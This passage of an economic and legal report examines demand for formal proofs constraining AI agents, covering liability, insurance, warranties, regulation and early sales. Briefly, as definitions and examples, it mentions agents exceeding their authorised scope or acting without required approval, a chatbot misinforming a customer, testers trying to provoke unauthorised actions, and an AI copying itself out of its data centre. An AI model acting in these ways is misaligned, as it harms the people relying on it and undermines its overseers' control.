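| 10% | $9,000 | −$4,000 | −$13,000 |
| 50% | $161,000 | $156,000 | −$5,000 |
| 75% | $256,000 | $256,000 | $0 |
| 100% | $351,000 | $356,000 | $5,000 |

On these figures, an ordinary gate is worth buying even if the company bears only 10% of the loss, but adding the proof isn't worthwhile until the company bears more than three-quarters. Stricter liability would therefore create demand for gates long before it created demand for proofs.

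A company that bears the whole loss may prefer to insure it. If the insurer charges 30% more than the claims it expects, the premium is $650,000 without a gate, $156,000 with the ordinary gate and $130,000 with the verified one. The proof then saves $26,000 in premiums for an extra $15,000, but only if the insurer can tell the two gates apart. If the insurer passes on only half the difference, the proof saves $13,000, which is less than it costs. Insurance can also reduce demand, because an insurer that charged $650,000 with or without a gate would remove the buyer's reason to have even the ordinary one.

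### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers treat AI differently depending on the kind of policy. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for other policies, including those that protect directors or cover professional mistakes. An executive who helped write the standard exclusions didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

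In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) interviews Erin Kenneally, who believes that many companies have already lost AI cover without noticing. She also claims that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so it would benefit if they believed this claim.

Carrier Management (2026) reported in August that cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying their policies, not adding exclusions. QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI caused it. But cyber policies usually cover security events such as break-ins, and an agent can lose money using only the access its owner gave it. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) explains that an expensive decision by a system working as designed may look more like an operational or professional loss. The shop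 that paid $60 twice could easily find that neither policy applies, because there was no injury or break-in.

Dedicated policies fill some of this gap. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. From 1 January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will sell a policy to American businesses that deploy agents. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), an "AI Incident" under the policy includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or failing to stay within established controls. The policy can cover unrecovered financial losses from such actions, as well as claims by other people.

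A company with formal rules could more easily show that its agent had exceeded its scope, because the rules define the scope exactly. If it could also prove that the gate blocks every action outside that scope, it would have a good argument for a lower premium on that part of the cover. Cowbell has not announced such a discount.

Insurers publish much more about what they cover than about what they examine. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports only early signs that insurers consider a company's AI practices. The insurers that explain their methods rely on measured performance. Munich Re assesses how often a model errs before guaranteeing its performance. Armilla, a start-up, introduced a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pays when a chatbot becomes less accurate than it was when first assessed. None of these insurers advertises a lower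 premium for a formal proof.

### AIUC-1

The most detailed account of the evidence behind an agent insurance policy concerns AIUC-1, the standard for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In July 2026 AIUC explained its method to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The seller shows which tools the agent may call, what limits apply to transactions, and the records of past calls. The seller may also require human approval for sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent do something unauthorised.

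A proof would be excellent evidence for the transaction limits. But going by AIUC's example, a configuration that limits each refund to $1,000 would be enough, which is much weaker evidence, and only a tester who thought to ask for $60 twice would find the problem. A proof also wouldn't save the seller the cost of testing, because the standard requires outside tests at least every three months, according to myctrl.tools' copy of the requirement, *Third-party testing of tool calls*.

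ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. It reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Even if an agent passed every test and the tests resembled its ordinary work, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,900, at 95% confidence. For an agent that takes 200,000 actions a year, that would allow about 100 failures. A proof can completely rule out one particular kind of failure, which ought to interest an insurer. The insurer would still want tests as well, because they cover failures that no proof can rule out, such as giving a caller wrong information.

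AIUC has a conflict of interest to manage. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that it writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance they make possible. Vendors choose their auditor and decide which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also helps applicants fix problems before it tests their agents, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, one of the accredited auditors.

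AIUC's founders answer that the company would lose money directly if certified agents caused losses. If so, it has a better reason to be strict than the privacy-seal companies, which paid nothing when a site misbehaved. How much better depends on how much of each claim AIUC itself pays. In the ElevenLabs announcement, its chief executive speaks of "leading insurers" offering the cover, so other companies presumably carry at least part of the risk.

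The same executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, run car crash tests, and that AI needs similar bodies. Insurers did a lot to establish crash tests. But a crash test subjects every car to the same collision, while two AIUC-1 certificates may cover agents with different tools, permissions and limits. An insurer that wanted to reward proofs would likewise need a standard property to be proved for each agent.

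### Why a discount is hard to calculate

Insurers set premiums from past claims, and agents have produced few. In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The actuary James Li adds in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents leave little record of what they did and may behave differently when given the same task. A policy gate helps with both problems because it can log every call and applies the same rules each time.

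An insurer with enough customers could measure whether verified gates reduce errors, which a single buyer can't. In the invented example, the ordinary gate leaves 2.4 errors per company each year and the verified gate leaves 2. If errors are independent, an insurer would need to observe about 110 companies with each kind of gate for a year before the expected difference was twice the typical random variation. That is feasible, but if errors were a hundred times rarer, it would need 11,000 of each, and their software would probably change before the results were clear.

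However, errors may not be independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance of losing $50,000 in a year. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $500,000. If the shops fail independently, the insurer will get more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years. Now suppose all the shops use the same gate, and the only risk is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a flaw in it. The expected cost is still $500,000 a year, but if someone finds a flaw, all 1,000 shops claim and the insurer owes $50 million. Carrier Management and Morgan Lewis report that insurers worry about a single model or platform causing losses at many customers.

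This may be the best argument for an insurer to pay for proofs. A proof about the shared gate can remove one cause of the $50 million year, and if it cost $15,000, the insurer could spread that over all 1,000 policies at $15 a shop. But the proof leaves other shared causes in place. If the payment company sends refunds twice, every shop that uses it has the same problem. A mistake in a widely used specification would also affect every shop that relies on it.

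### Lessons from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance has already gone through much of this. According to Fenwick, older policies covered cyber losses by default because they didn't mention them, until insurers added exclusions and then sold separate cyber policies. Good security did not automatically make those policies cheaper. A 2019 study by Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, and colleagues examined the pricing rules that insurers had filed with American states. The simplest rules set a flat rate. Others based the price on a company's revenue or assets and its line of business, and only some adjusted it for the company's security.

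Insurers became stricter after ransomware claims rose around 2020. Many refused to cover companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second form of identification besides a password. Security measures became a condition of cover more than a way to get a discount, so companies that might never have paid extra for them needed them to get insured.

That measure suited insurers because they could ask about it in one question, and its absence had contributed to many claims. For agents, "Is there a proof that total refunds never exceed the price paid?" is a better question than "Does the agent come with a proof?", because a seller could answer yes to the second by proving something trivial. An insurer could have an expert check the refund proof for a gate once, then accept it from every customer who uses that gate.

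The customer would still have to answer truthfully about the proof's assumptions. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication throughout its systems when it used it only for the firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Similarly, a shop might get a discount for using a verified program, but if it told its insurer that only that program issues refunds and an employee had been making refunds by hand, the insurer could try to cancel the policy or refuse a claim.

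### Seller warranties

A seller can take on the loss by offering a warranty. Suppose two sellers each offer $50,000 for every breach of a refund rule. The careful seller expects one breach a year per hundred customers, so the warranty costs it $500 per customer. The careless seller expects one breach a year for every two customers, so the warranty costs it $25,000 per customer. If buyers will pay $5,000 a year more for an agent with the warranty, the careful seller gains $4,500 per customer and the careless one loses $20,000. Only the careful seller should want to offer the warranty, so a buyer can treat it as evidence that the seller expects few breaches, without reading the specification.

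A warranty fails if the seller can't pay or the terms exclude the likely losses. Since 2018, CrowdStrike has offered customers of its managed security service a warranty of up to $1 million against breaches. CrowdStrike's July 2024 outage was not a breach, so the warranty didn't cover it. A start-up with little money can promise any amount, because bankruptcy limits what it will pay.

Most software contracts disclaim warranties. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* observes that products written entirely by AI come with the same "as is" terms as software from decades ago. It describes a hypothetical warranty based on how well the software does in tests, but says no company was known to offer one in February 2026. Underwriters had no category for the risk, and investors would see the warranty as a liability the company had accepted voluntarily.

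A proof could make a warranty easier to offer, because it defines a breach exactly and makes a breach less likely. The seller should warrant the plain sentence "no customer gets back more than they paid" rather than the formal theorem, because the theorem may remain true when an assumption fails and the shop loses money. If the seller pays whenever the plain sentence turns out to be false, the seller also has a reason to check the assumptions.

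The buyer might then not care about the proof, because it would be buying a promise of compensation. The seller would decide whether a proof was the cheapest way to limit its payouts. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete on their ability to insure and warrant what their agents do, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". In that market, demand for proofs would come from the sellers, much as it did at Intel.

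### The airline that answered for its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page on the site correctly stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid the normal fare, flew, and then applied for the discount, which the airline refused.

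Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it decided that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the principle that a company is responsible for what its chatbot says is an ordinary one. Li writes that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, so the law attributes their acts to their owners.

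A verified policy gate would not have helped Air Canada. It would have enforced the real fare policy and refused the late refund, as the airline did, and the airline would still have owed the money because of what the chatbot had promised. A rule that the chatbot answer fare questions only by quoting approved text could have prevented the dispute. Someone could prove that the software follows such a rule, but the approved text would still have to be right.

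### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The maker can't exclude this liability by contract, and may also be liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from updates or from a failure to provide security updates the product needed.

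The directive increases the maker's share of some losses, but not those in most of the examples so far. It lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used only for business. A person could claim if an agent that controls home heating caused a fire, but a customer whose money went to the wrong account would have to rely on a contract or on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

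A proof might help the maker of the heating agent if the dispute were about the proved property. Suppose the maker has proved that the agent never sets the boiler above a safe temperature, and the records show that every assumption held. That is good evidence that the cause of the harm was elsewhere. Under the directive, a court may presume a defect if complicated technology makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A short specification with a valid proof could help the maker rebut that presumption.

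The court can also order the maker to disclose evidence, which would include the list of assumptions. If a failed temperature sensor caused the fire and the list excludes that failure from the proof, the claimant has written evidence that the maker knew of the gap. Leaving the gap off the list would be worse, because it would make the guarantee misleading. The maker is better off naming the gap and adding a protection for it, such as a mechanical cut-off.

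### Negligence and false claims in the United States

The United States has no single federal law on liability for AI agents, so most claims depend on state law and contracts. When a loss is purely financial, courts often hold the buyer and seller to their contract, which usually favours the seller. If someone outside the contract suffers a loss, courts often ask whether anyone was negligent.

A well-known test for negligence comes from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a defendant is liable for omitting a precaution if

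B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the harm. For the invented company, the proof adds $15,000 to the cost of a gate and prevents $20,000 of expected losses, so leaving it out would be negligent. With a slightly better ordinary gate, the omission would be reasonable. Courts rarely have such precise numbers, but the direction is clear. As proofs get cheaper, B falls, and going without one becomes harder to defend.

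A company also can't rely on the defense that its competitors don't use proofs. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand decided a case about two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to verified gates, though someone would first have to suffer a large loss that a proof would clearly have prevented.

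Sellers also face a risk if they overstate what a proof covers. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, acted against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on ordinary text. A valid proof strongly supports a claim about the exact property it covers, but it does not protect a seller who advertises an agent that makes no mistakes.

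### What regulators and public buyers ask for

Neither the EU's rules nor the federal government's require a mathematical proof.

| Rule | Timing | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | From August 2026 in the original text, but the Commission proposed a delay | Mostly processes, with tests against chosen thresholds |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Secure processes and some results |
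| US federal rules on government AI | From 2025, with safeguards for high-impact uses due by April 2026 | Testing, risk assessment and monitoring |
| Licensed independent verifiers | Proposed | Results, with the verifier choosing the method |

The AI Act's high-risk duties cover systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they don't apply to an ordinary refund agent. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", wording that fits a success rate much better than a proof. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. For most listed uses, the maker assesses its own compliance.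 If the European standards that support the Act accepted a proof as evidence of compliance, makers could have a reason to buy one even though the Act doesn't require it.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring a result. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, though it largely excludes agents that exist only as online services. Products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, but makers don't have to prove that there are no unknown ones. Makers must also test regularly and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Proofs like those for the 123 open-source libraries could help with this, but fuzzing and ordinary review are also acceptable.

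In the United States, two April 2025 memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the main AI rules for federal agencies. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. Senior officials can waive these safeguards, as purchasing offices once waived the Orange Book. In January 2026, OMB withdrew a government-wide requirement that software suppliers attest to following secure development practices, leaving each agency to decide what to ask of them. A 2024 White House report on software security encouraged formal methods but did not make them a condition of bidding.

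Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market of licensed private regulators. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private bodies to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these bodies but could choose which. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, included a related plan, and an early version would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage.

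A licensed verifier could require a proof for refund limits and tests for everything a proof can't cover. It could also revise its requirements without waiting for a new law. But companies would tend to choose the most lenient verifier, as vendors already do with security evaluations. The government would have to inspect the verifiers' results and withdraw licences, which takes much the same expertise as regulating the agents directly.

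### The case for requiring proofs, and the case against

Supporters of a mandate can argue that third parties harmed by an agent may never discover which company's agent it was. Suing is slow, and a bankrupt company can't pay damages. A mandate would apply before the harm occurs. It could also make sellers' guarantees comparable. If it assured a vendor of thousands of customers, the vendor could spread the cost of a good specification across them, so each would pay little.

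Opponents can point out that buyers who gain little would also have to pay. In the invented example, the verified gate leaves the invoice-paying company $356,000 better off and the shop with small orders $32,000 worse off. If there are 12 such shops for every invoice payer, a mandate covering everyone costs more than it saves. A threshold based on the value an agent can move would avoid most of that waste, though companies might split their work among several agents to stay below it.

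Regulatory capture is another danger, because the companies that understand the subject best would help write the rule. A cloud provider could propose its own policy language as the required format, and firms that sell proofs could argue for properties that suit their tools. Either could present its preference as a safety measure, and few officials would have the expertise to object.

The most serious objection to a mandate is that it could lock in a poor specification. If the law required only a proof that no *single* refund exceeds the price, a seller that proved the better rule, which limits total refunds, would get no credit for it. Correcting the law could take years; the EU's first product liability directive lasted almost four decades. The people writing the mandate would also have to choose which properties to require before anyone has much data on which failures cause the largest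 losses.

A mandate makes most sense where the property is simple, stable and important to people outside the sale. A rule that payment agents may send money only to accounts their customers have approved might qualify, but refund policies and most other business rules would not. For those, regulators could allow, but not require, a proof in place of particular tests, as aviation authorities do. That would impose no cost on sellers who prefer testing, but it would create demand only where the law already requires tests that are expensive enough to be worth replacing.

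## Telling paying demand from investment and publicity

No regulator yet requires a proof about an AI agent, so any demand in 2026 has to come from buyers who choose to pay. Publicity and hiring by verification companies are easy to mistake for this demand. On 29 October 2026, the verification company &Truth introduced itself publicly with a feature in the New York Times. Ullrich (2026), one of the main developers of Lean, announced the same day that he had joined as "Chief Lean Officer" and that the company was hiring. Harmonic and SF-Tensor, which also use Lean, made announcements around the same time, and Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* treats all three as part of a trend. So far the trend is among sellers, and they could have made these announcements without having any customers.

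### Seven kinds of evidence

Evidence of demand is stronger the more a buyer has given up to provide it. The table runs from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the buyer gives up | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated interest | Nothing | Saying yes is free |
| A funding round | Nothing, since investors supply the money | Investors are betting on future customers |
| A free trial | Staff time | Engineers may try things their company would never buy |
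| A bundled feature | Money, but for the whole bundle | The buyer may not know the feature is there |
| A paid contract | Money for the proof itself | One enthusiast may have pushed it through |
| A renewal | More money, after seeing the results | Leaving may be harder than staying |
| A tender that excludes unverified products | Every cheaper or more capable rival without a proof | Officials may waive the rule |

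The order is only a rough guide, since a trial that occupies four engineers for six months is stronger evidence of demand than a $5,000 contract. The last row can also mislead, because American agencies wrote Orange Book classes into requests for bids and then dropped them. A requirement is strong evidence only once it has led the buyer to reject a product it would otherwise have bought.

### What $70 million shows

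&Truth, founded in early 2026, raised $70 million in seed funding, according to *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026). The company plans to build tools that check code in many programming languages and produce proofs that others can inspect. It described its investors as leaders in AI safety and venture capital but did not name them or disclose a valuation. Kim mentions no customers.

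It can make sense to invest in a company that will probably fail. Suppose the $70 million bought a quarter of &Truth, valuing the whole company at $280 million. An investor who thinks it 95% likely that too few customers will ever pay could still reasonably invest if the company would be worth at least $5.6 billion in the other 5% of cases, ignoring the years of waiting.

&Truth estimates that AI speeds up verification at least 100 times and that its own automation adds another factor of 100. Kim notes that &Truth published no benchmarks to support these estimates. A 10,000-fold gain would shrink the 20 person-years behind seL4's proof to about three and a half hours. That would remove the cost that put off many of Galois's potential clients, but &Truth would still have to find out how many of them wanted a proof.

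### Free proofs and free substitutes

Theorem, which worked with Anthropic on the proofs for 123 libraries, has offered free help to open-source projects. If many projects accept, that will show that maintainers think a proof is worth some of their time, but not how much they would pay for one. Most have little money anyway. A better test will come when the free work ends and the code changes. If maintainers then keep the proofs up to date, or find a sponsor to pay for the updates, that will show that they value the proofs.

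Open-source maintainers also have a free alternative. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces regular scans of projects by the company's strongest models. A maintainer who gets a list of bugs for free may see little reason to pay for a proof that there are no more. But people have to review what the scans find, and they have fallen behind. Over six months, Anthropic found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. A proof checker's results don't need this review, though someone still has to read the specification.

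Harmonic lets anyone sign up for its proof tool. Its web page for the tool, *Aristotle*, presents two case studies. In one, the tool found bugs in a Tensordyne chip design that appear only after 110,000 clock cycles. In the other, a version of the open-source arithmetic library LibTomMath that runs 31–38% faster came with a proof that it meets the same specification. These are good demonstrations that the tool works, but they don't establish that anyone paid for it, because a case study can come from a trial or a partnership as well as a sale.

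EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) mentions another possible customer, General Atomics, which reported a four-hour exercise in converting and verifying code at a fusion research facility. Work that brief is a trial, but it would become evidence of demand if the facility then bought the tool for its control software.

### Curve's contract with Sequent

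The clearest sale of 2026 came from Sequent, a London start-up with a paying customer in Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts. Sequent raised $2.2 million in November, about a thirtieth of &Truth's round.

Dina (2026), in *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*, traces the sale to a mistake in 2021. Charles Cooper, now Sequent's chief executive, leads work on Vyper, a programming language for smart contracts, and accidentally introduced a flaw into its compiler. A contract can put a lock on several functions so that nobody can start one while another is half finished. The faulty compiler gave each function a separate lock, so an attacker inside one function could still enter another. In July 2023 attackers used the flaw to take more than $60 million from other projects and from older pools at Curve, which are contracts that hold depositors'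 money for others to trade against. The pools' source code had the lock in the right place, so reading it would not have revealed the flaw.

After the attack, Ramana Kumar, a former Google DeepMind safety researcher who had helped create the verified compiler CakeML, offered to help prove Vyper's compiler correct. That work led the two to found Sequent. Its product, Alan, takes safety rules in plain language and searches for proofs of them.

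According to Dina, Alan's proof covers one type of Curve pool and shows that there is a limit to how much any user can extract from its depositors. Like the cap on total refunds, the limit holds for sequences of actions as well as single ones. Michael Egorov, Curve's chief executive, said that whenever the code changes, "we can prove depositors' money stays protected by the same limit".

Curve's other types of pool would each need a proof. Depositors can also lose money without anyone breaking the rule, for example if a token in the pool becomes worthless. In August 2022 attackers sent visitors to a fake copy of Curve's website and stole several hundred thousand dollars without touching the pools' code. Depositors should also ask whether the proof covers the compiled program or only the source, because a proof about the source would not have caught the faulty locks in 2023.

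This is a real sale of a behavioural guarantee that customers would miss, but the circumstances were about as favourable as a seller could hope for. Curve had seen this kind of loss at first hand and already depended on the language that Sequent's chief executive maintains. A second sale, to a customer without those reasons to buy, would give investors better evidence of demand. Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026) reports that Sequent will concentrate on smart contracts at first, so its next sales may not reveal much about demand from businesses that deploy AI agents.

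Smart contracts also provide the best public evidence of renewal. Aave's token holders first voted to pay Certora in 2022 and have since voted to keep paying. But even in this market, large losses don't reliably lead to spending on prevention. *Security Alliance's latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026) describes a security group for the Ethereum ecosystem that is struggling to raise money while thefts are unusually common. The group's work helps everyone, so each project can leave the others to pay for it. Curve's proof is much easier to sell because it protects Curve's own depositors.

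### The customers of AgentCore Policy

Amazon's policy gate reaches far more companies than Sequent does, but it is harder to tell what they are paying for. When Amazon announced Policy at its 2025 conference, it named 16 organisations that trust AgentCore, including Workday, Thomson Reuters, Swisscom and one of Amazon's own divisions. AgentCore is the whole platform for building and running agents. Most of the 16 must have chosen it before the gate existed, so the list is not evidence of demand for the gate, let alone for proofs about its rules.

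AWS's announcement advertises "real-time, deterministic controls" that block unauthorised actions, and does not mention proof. Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2025) likewise describes access control, speed, rules written in ordinary language and alignment with audit requirements. If AWS's marketing staff thought automated reasoning would win customers, they would presumably have put it near the top of the announcement. Neither source gives the number of customers using Policy.

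Some evidence suggests that customers have a need proofs could meet. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said at the conference that most customers feel "blocked from being able to deploy agents to their most valuable, critical use cases". Garman was introducing a product to solve that problem, so he was probably exaggerating somewhat. Constellation Research's examples are mostly less critical. The PGA Tour uses an agent to write about golfers, and Grupo Elfa uses three to process price quotes. A bad quote could lose money, but an ordinary check that blocks quotes below a minimum price would prevent most of those losses.

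Even detailed usage figures might not show whether customers would pay for automated reasoning. AWS runs some of its checks automatically when an administrator attaches rules, so the figures can include customers who have never heard of the technology. AWS could learn more by counting how often administrators change a rule after the analysis finds a fault. It would learn most by charging separately for the analysis, even a few dollars a month, and seeing which customers kept it.

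### What firms ask their suppliers for

Surveys show that companies worry about actions that a proof could constrain. In the *AI Agent Survey* (2025), which the consulting firm PwC conducted with about 300 American executives, only about a fifth trusted agents with financial transactions, compared with 38% for data analysis. The executives were stating an interest in agents they can trust, and a proof is one of several things that might satisfy that interest.

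People who build agents have mostly bought monitoring and testing rather than proof of correctness. LangChain, which sells tools for building, monitoring and testing agents, surveyed more than 1,300 people for *State of Agent Engineering* (2025). About a third named quality as the main obstacle to putting agents to work. Nearly nine in ten had some way of monitoring what their agents did, and about half ran tests on prepared examples. LangChain's customers are probably overrepresented, but the figures fit JPMorganChase's letter to its suppliers, in which the bank asked for continuous evidence that controls work and never mentioned proof.

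Security questionnaires follow the same pattern. The Cloud Security Alliance's standard questionnaire for AI suppliers asks whether they have particular controls, such as access management and logging. The EU's model AI contract clauses for public buyers, updated in 2025, cover risk management, records, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. A supplier could satisfy either without proving anything. A proof might support one answer on a form with hundreds of questions, and the person scoring the form may have no way to give credit for it.

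Security experts value proof more highly, but it isn't their first priority. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop they held, where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects by importance. Formal verification of security properties, such as a guarantee that an AI system can't copy itself out of its data centre, came ninth. Frameworks for controlling what agents are allowed to do came third.

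Formal verification's exact rank depends on very few experts. The researchers scored the top rating on the experts' five-point scale as 100, the next as 10 and the middle one as 1. Formal verification averaged 35.2, which is what ten experts would produce with three top ratings, five second-highest and two middle ones. If one expert had given a top rating instead of a second-highest one, the average would have risen to 44.2 and the rank to fourth.

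It did much worse on cost-effectiveness, which the study defines as

importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Formal verification scored 0.03, well outside the top ten. Methods for auditing AI companies and systems scored 1.74, nearly 60 times as much, though the experts rated them only slightly more important. Effort here includes coordination and practical difficulty as well as money. The study appeared in July 2026, before AI wrote the proofs for the 123 libraries and Signal, so a panel asked today might rate the effort lower. Gekker and colleagues disclose that one of them co-founded a start-up whose products fit the recommendations on agents, including formal verification. The panel was deciding what the field should work on, not what to buy.

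### What consumers say they would pay

Nobody has yet sold consumers a verified agent, so the closest evidence comes from experiments with labels on connected devices such as cameras and smart televisions. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Shane Johnson and colleagues (2020) asked people in Britain to choose between imaginary products. A security label made people more likely to choose a device and willing to pay more for it.

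No money changed hands in that experiment. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) gave 180 participants a reason to answer honestly by attaching real consequences to their answers. The participants still paid a significant premium for better security and privacy practices. They valued multi-factor authentication least among the improvements, mainly because it is a nuisance to use. Buyers could react the same way to a gate that often refuses reasonable requests.

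A field experiment had a more discouraging result. In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy* (2012), Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch let people buy DVDs from two online shops, one of which asked for more sensitive personal information. When that shop was one euro cheaper, almost everyone bought from it. When the prices were the same, the two shops sold about equally well, although most buyers said afterwards that they cared about data protection.

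People say they would pay more than they actually do, partly because saying "$10 more" commits them to nothing and makes them look responsible. Experiments also draw attention to the label, while in a shop it competes with the price, brand and reviews, and many shoppers never notice it. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) compared hypothetical with real payments across 28 studies and found that the typical hypothetical figure was 1.35 times the real one, with a few far higher. If people say they would pay $10 more for a verified shopping agent, dividing by 1.35 gives about $7.40. If only 30% of them notice the label when they choose an agent, the seller can expect an average of about $2.20 extra per customer.

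Even that may be too optimistic for agents. A shopper understands roughly what it means for a stranger to watch through a home camera. "The agent sends money only to accounts you have approved" is just as clear, but a shopper can't learn that from a "formally verified" label, and most consumers will never read past the label.

### Signs to watch until the end of 2028

| Where to look | Demand is growing if | Demand is stalling if |
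|---|---|---|
| Sequent and its competitors | Curve renews, and firms outside crypto sign paid contracts | New customers are all crypto projects that have just lost money |
| Cloud platforms | A provider charges separately for proofs about a gate, and customers pay | Proofs remain a free extra that few administrators use |
| Free work for open-source projects | Maintainers or sponsors pay to keep proofs current | The proofs lapse after a few new versions |
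| Insurance | An insurer publishes a lower premium for a named, proved property | Application forms ask only about logs, tests and human approval |
| Tenders | A buyer rejects a cheaper agent because it lacks a proof | Buyers ask for proof and then waive it |
| Later funding rounds | Companies report revenue from repeat customers | Companies raise money again on technical results alone |

Some of these have dates. Cowbell's policies for businesses that deploy agents start in January 2027, so the first annual renewals will come a year later, when Cowbell will have some claims to learn from. Most duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin in December 2027, and software makers will have to decide by then whether proofs are a cheap way to meet any of them. A contract that Curve signed in 2026 would probably come up for renewal within the period, though Curve and Sequent may not announce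 it.

The tender row deserves the most weight and will probably be the last to change. One bank rejecting a cheaper payment agent because the agent had no proof would be better evidence than several more funding rounds the size of &Truth's. Such decisions are usually private, but a seller can ask customers which competing products they rejected and why, and so may learn of them long before an outside investor does.

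Demand could also grow without appearing in any of these places. Intel used proofs to avoid recalls and to replace simulation, and its customers never bought them. If the companies that build agents start using proofs the same way, the spending will show up as engineers' salaries and computing bills. Outsiders would then have to look for job advertisements, published specifications and proofs that companies rerun with each release. Independent verification firms might be losing customers even while the use of proofs was growing.
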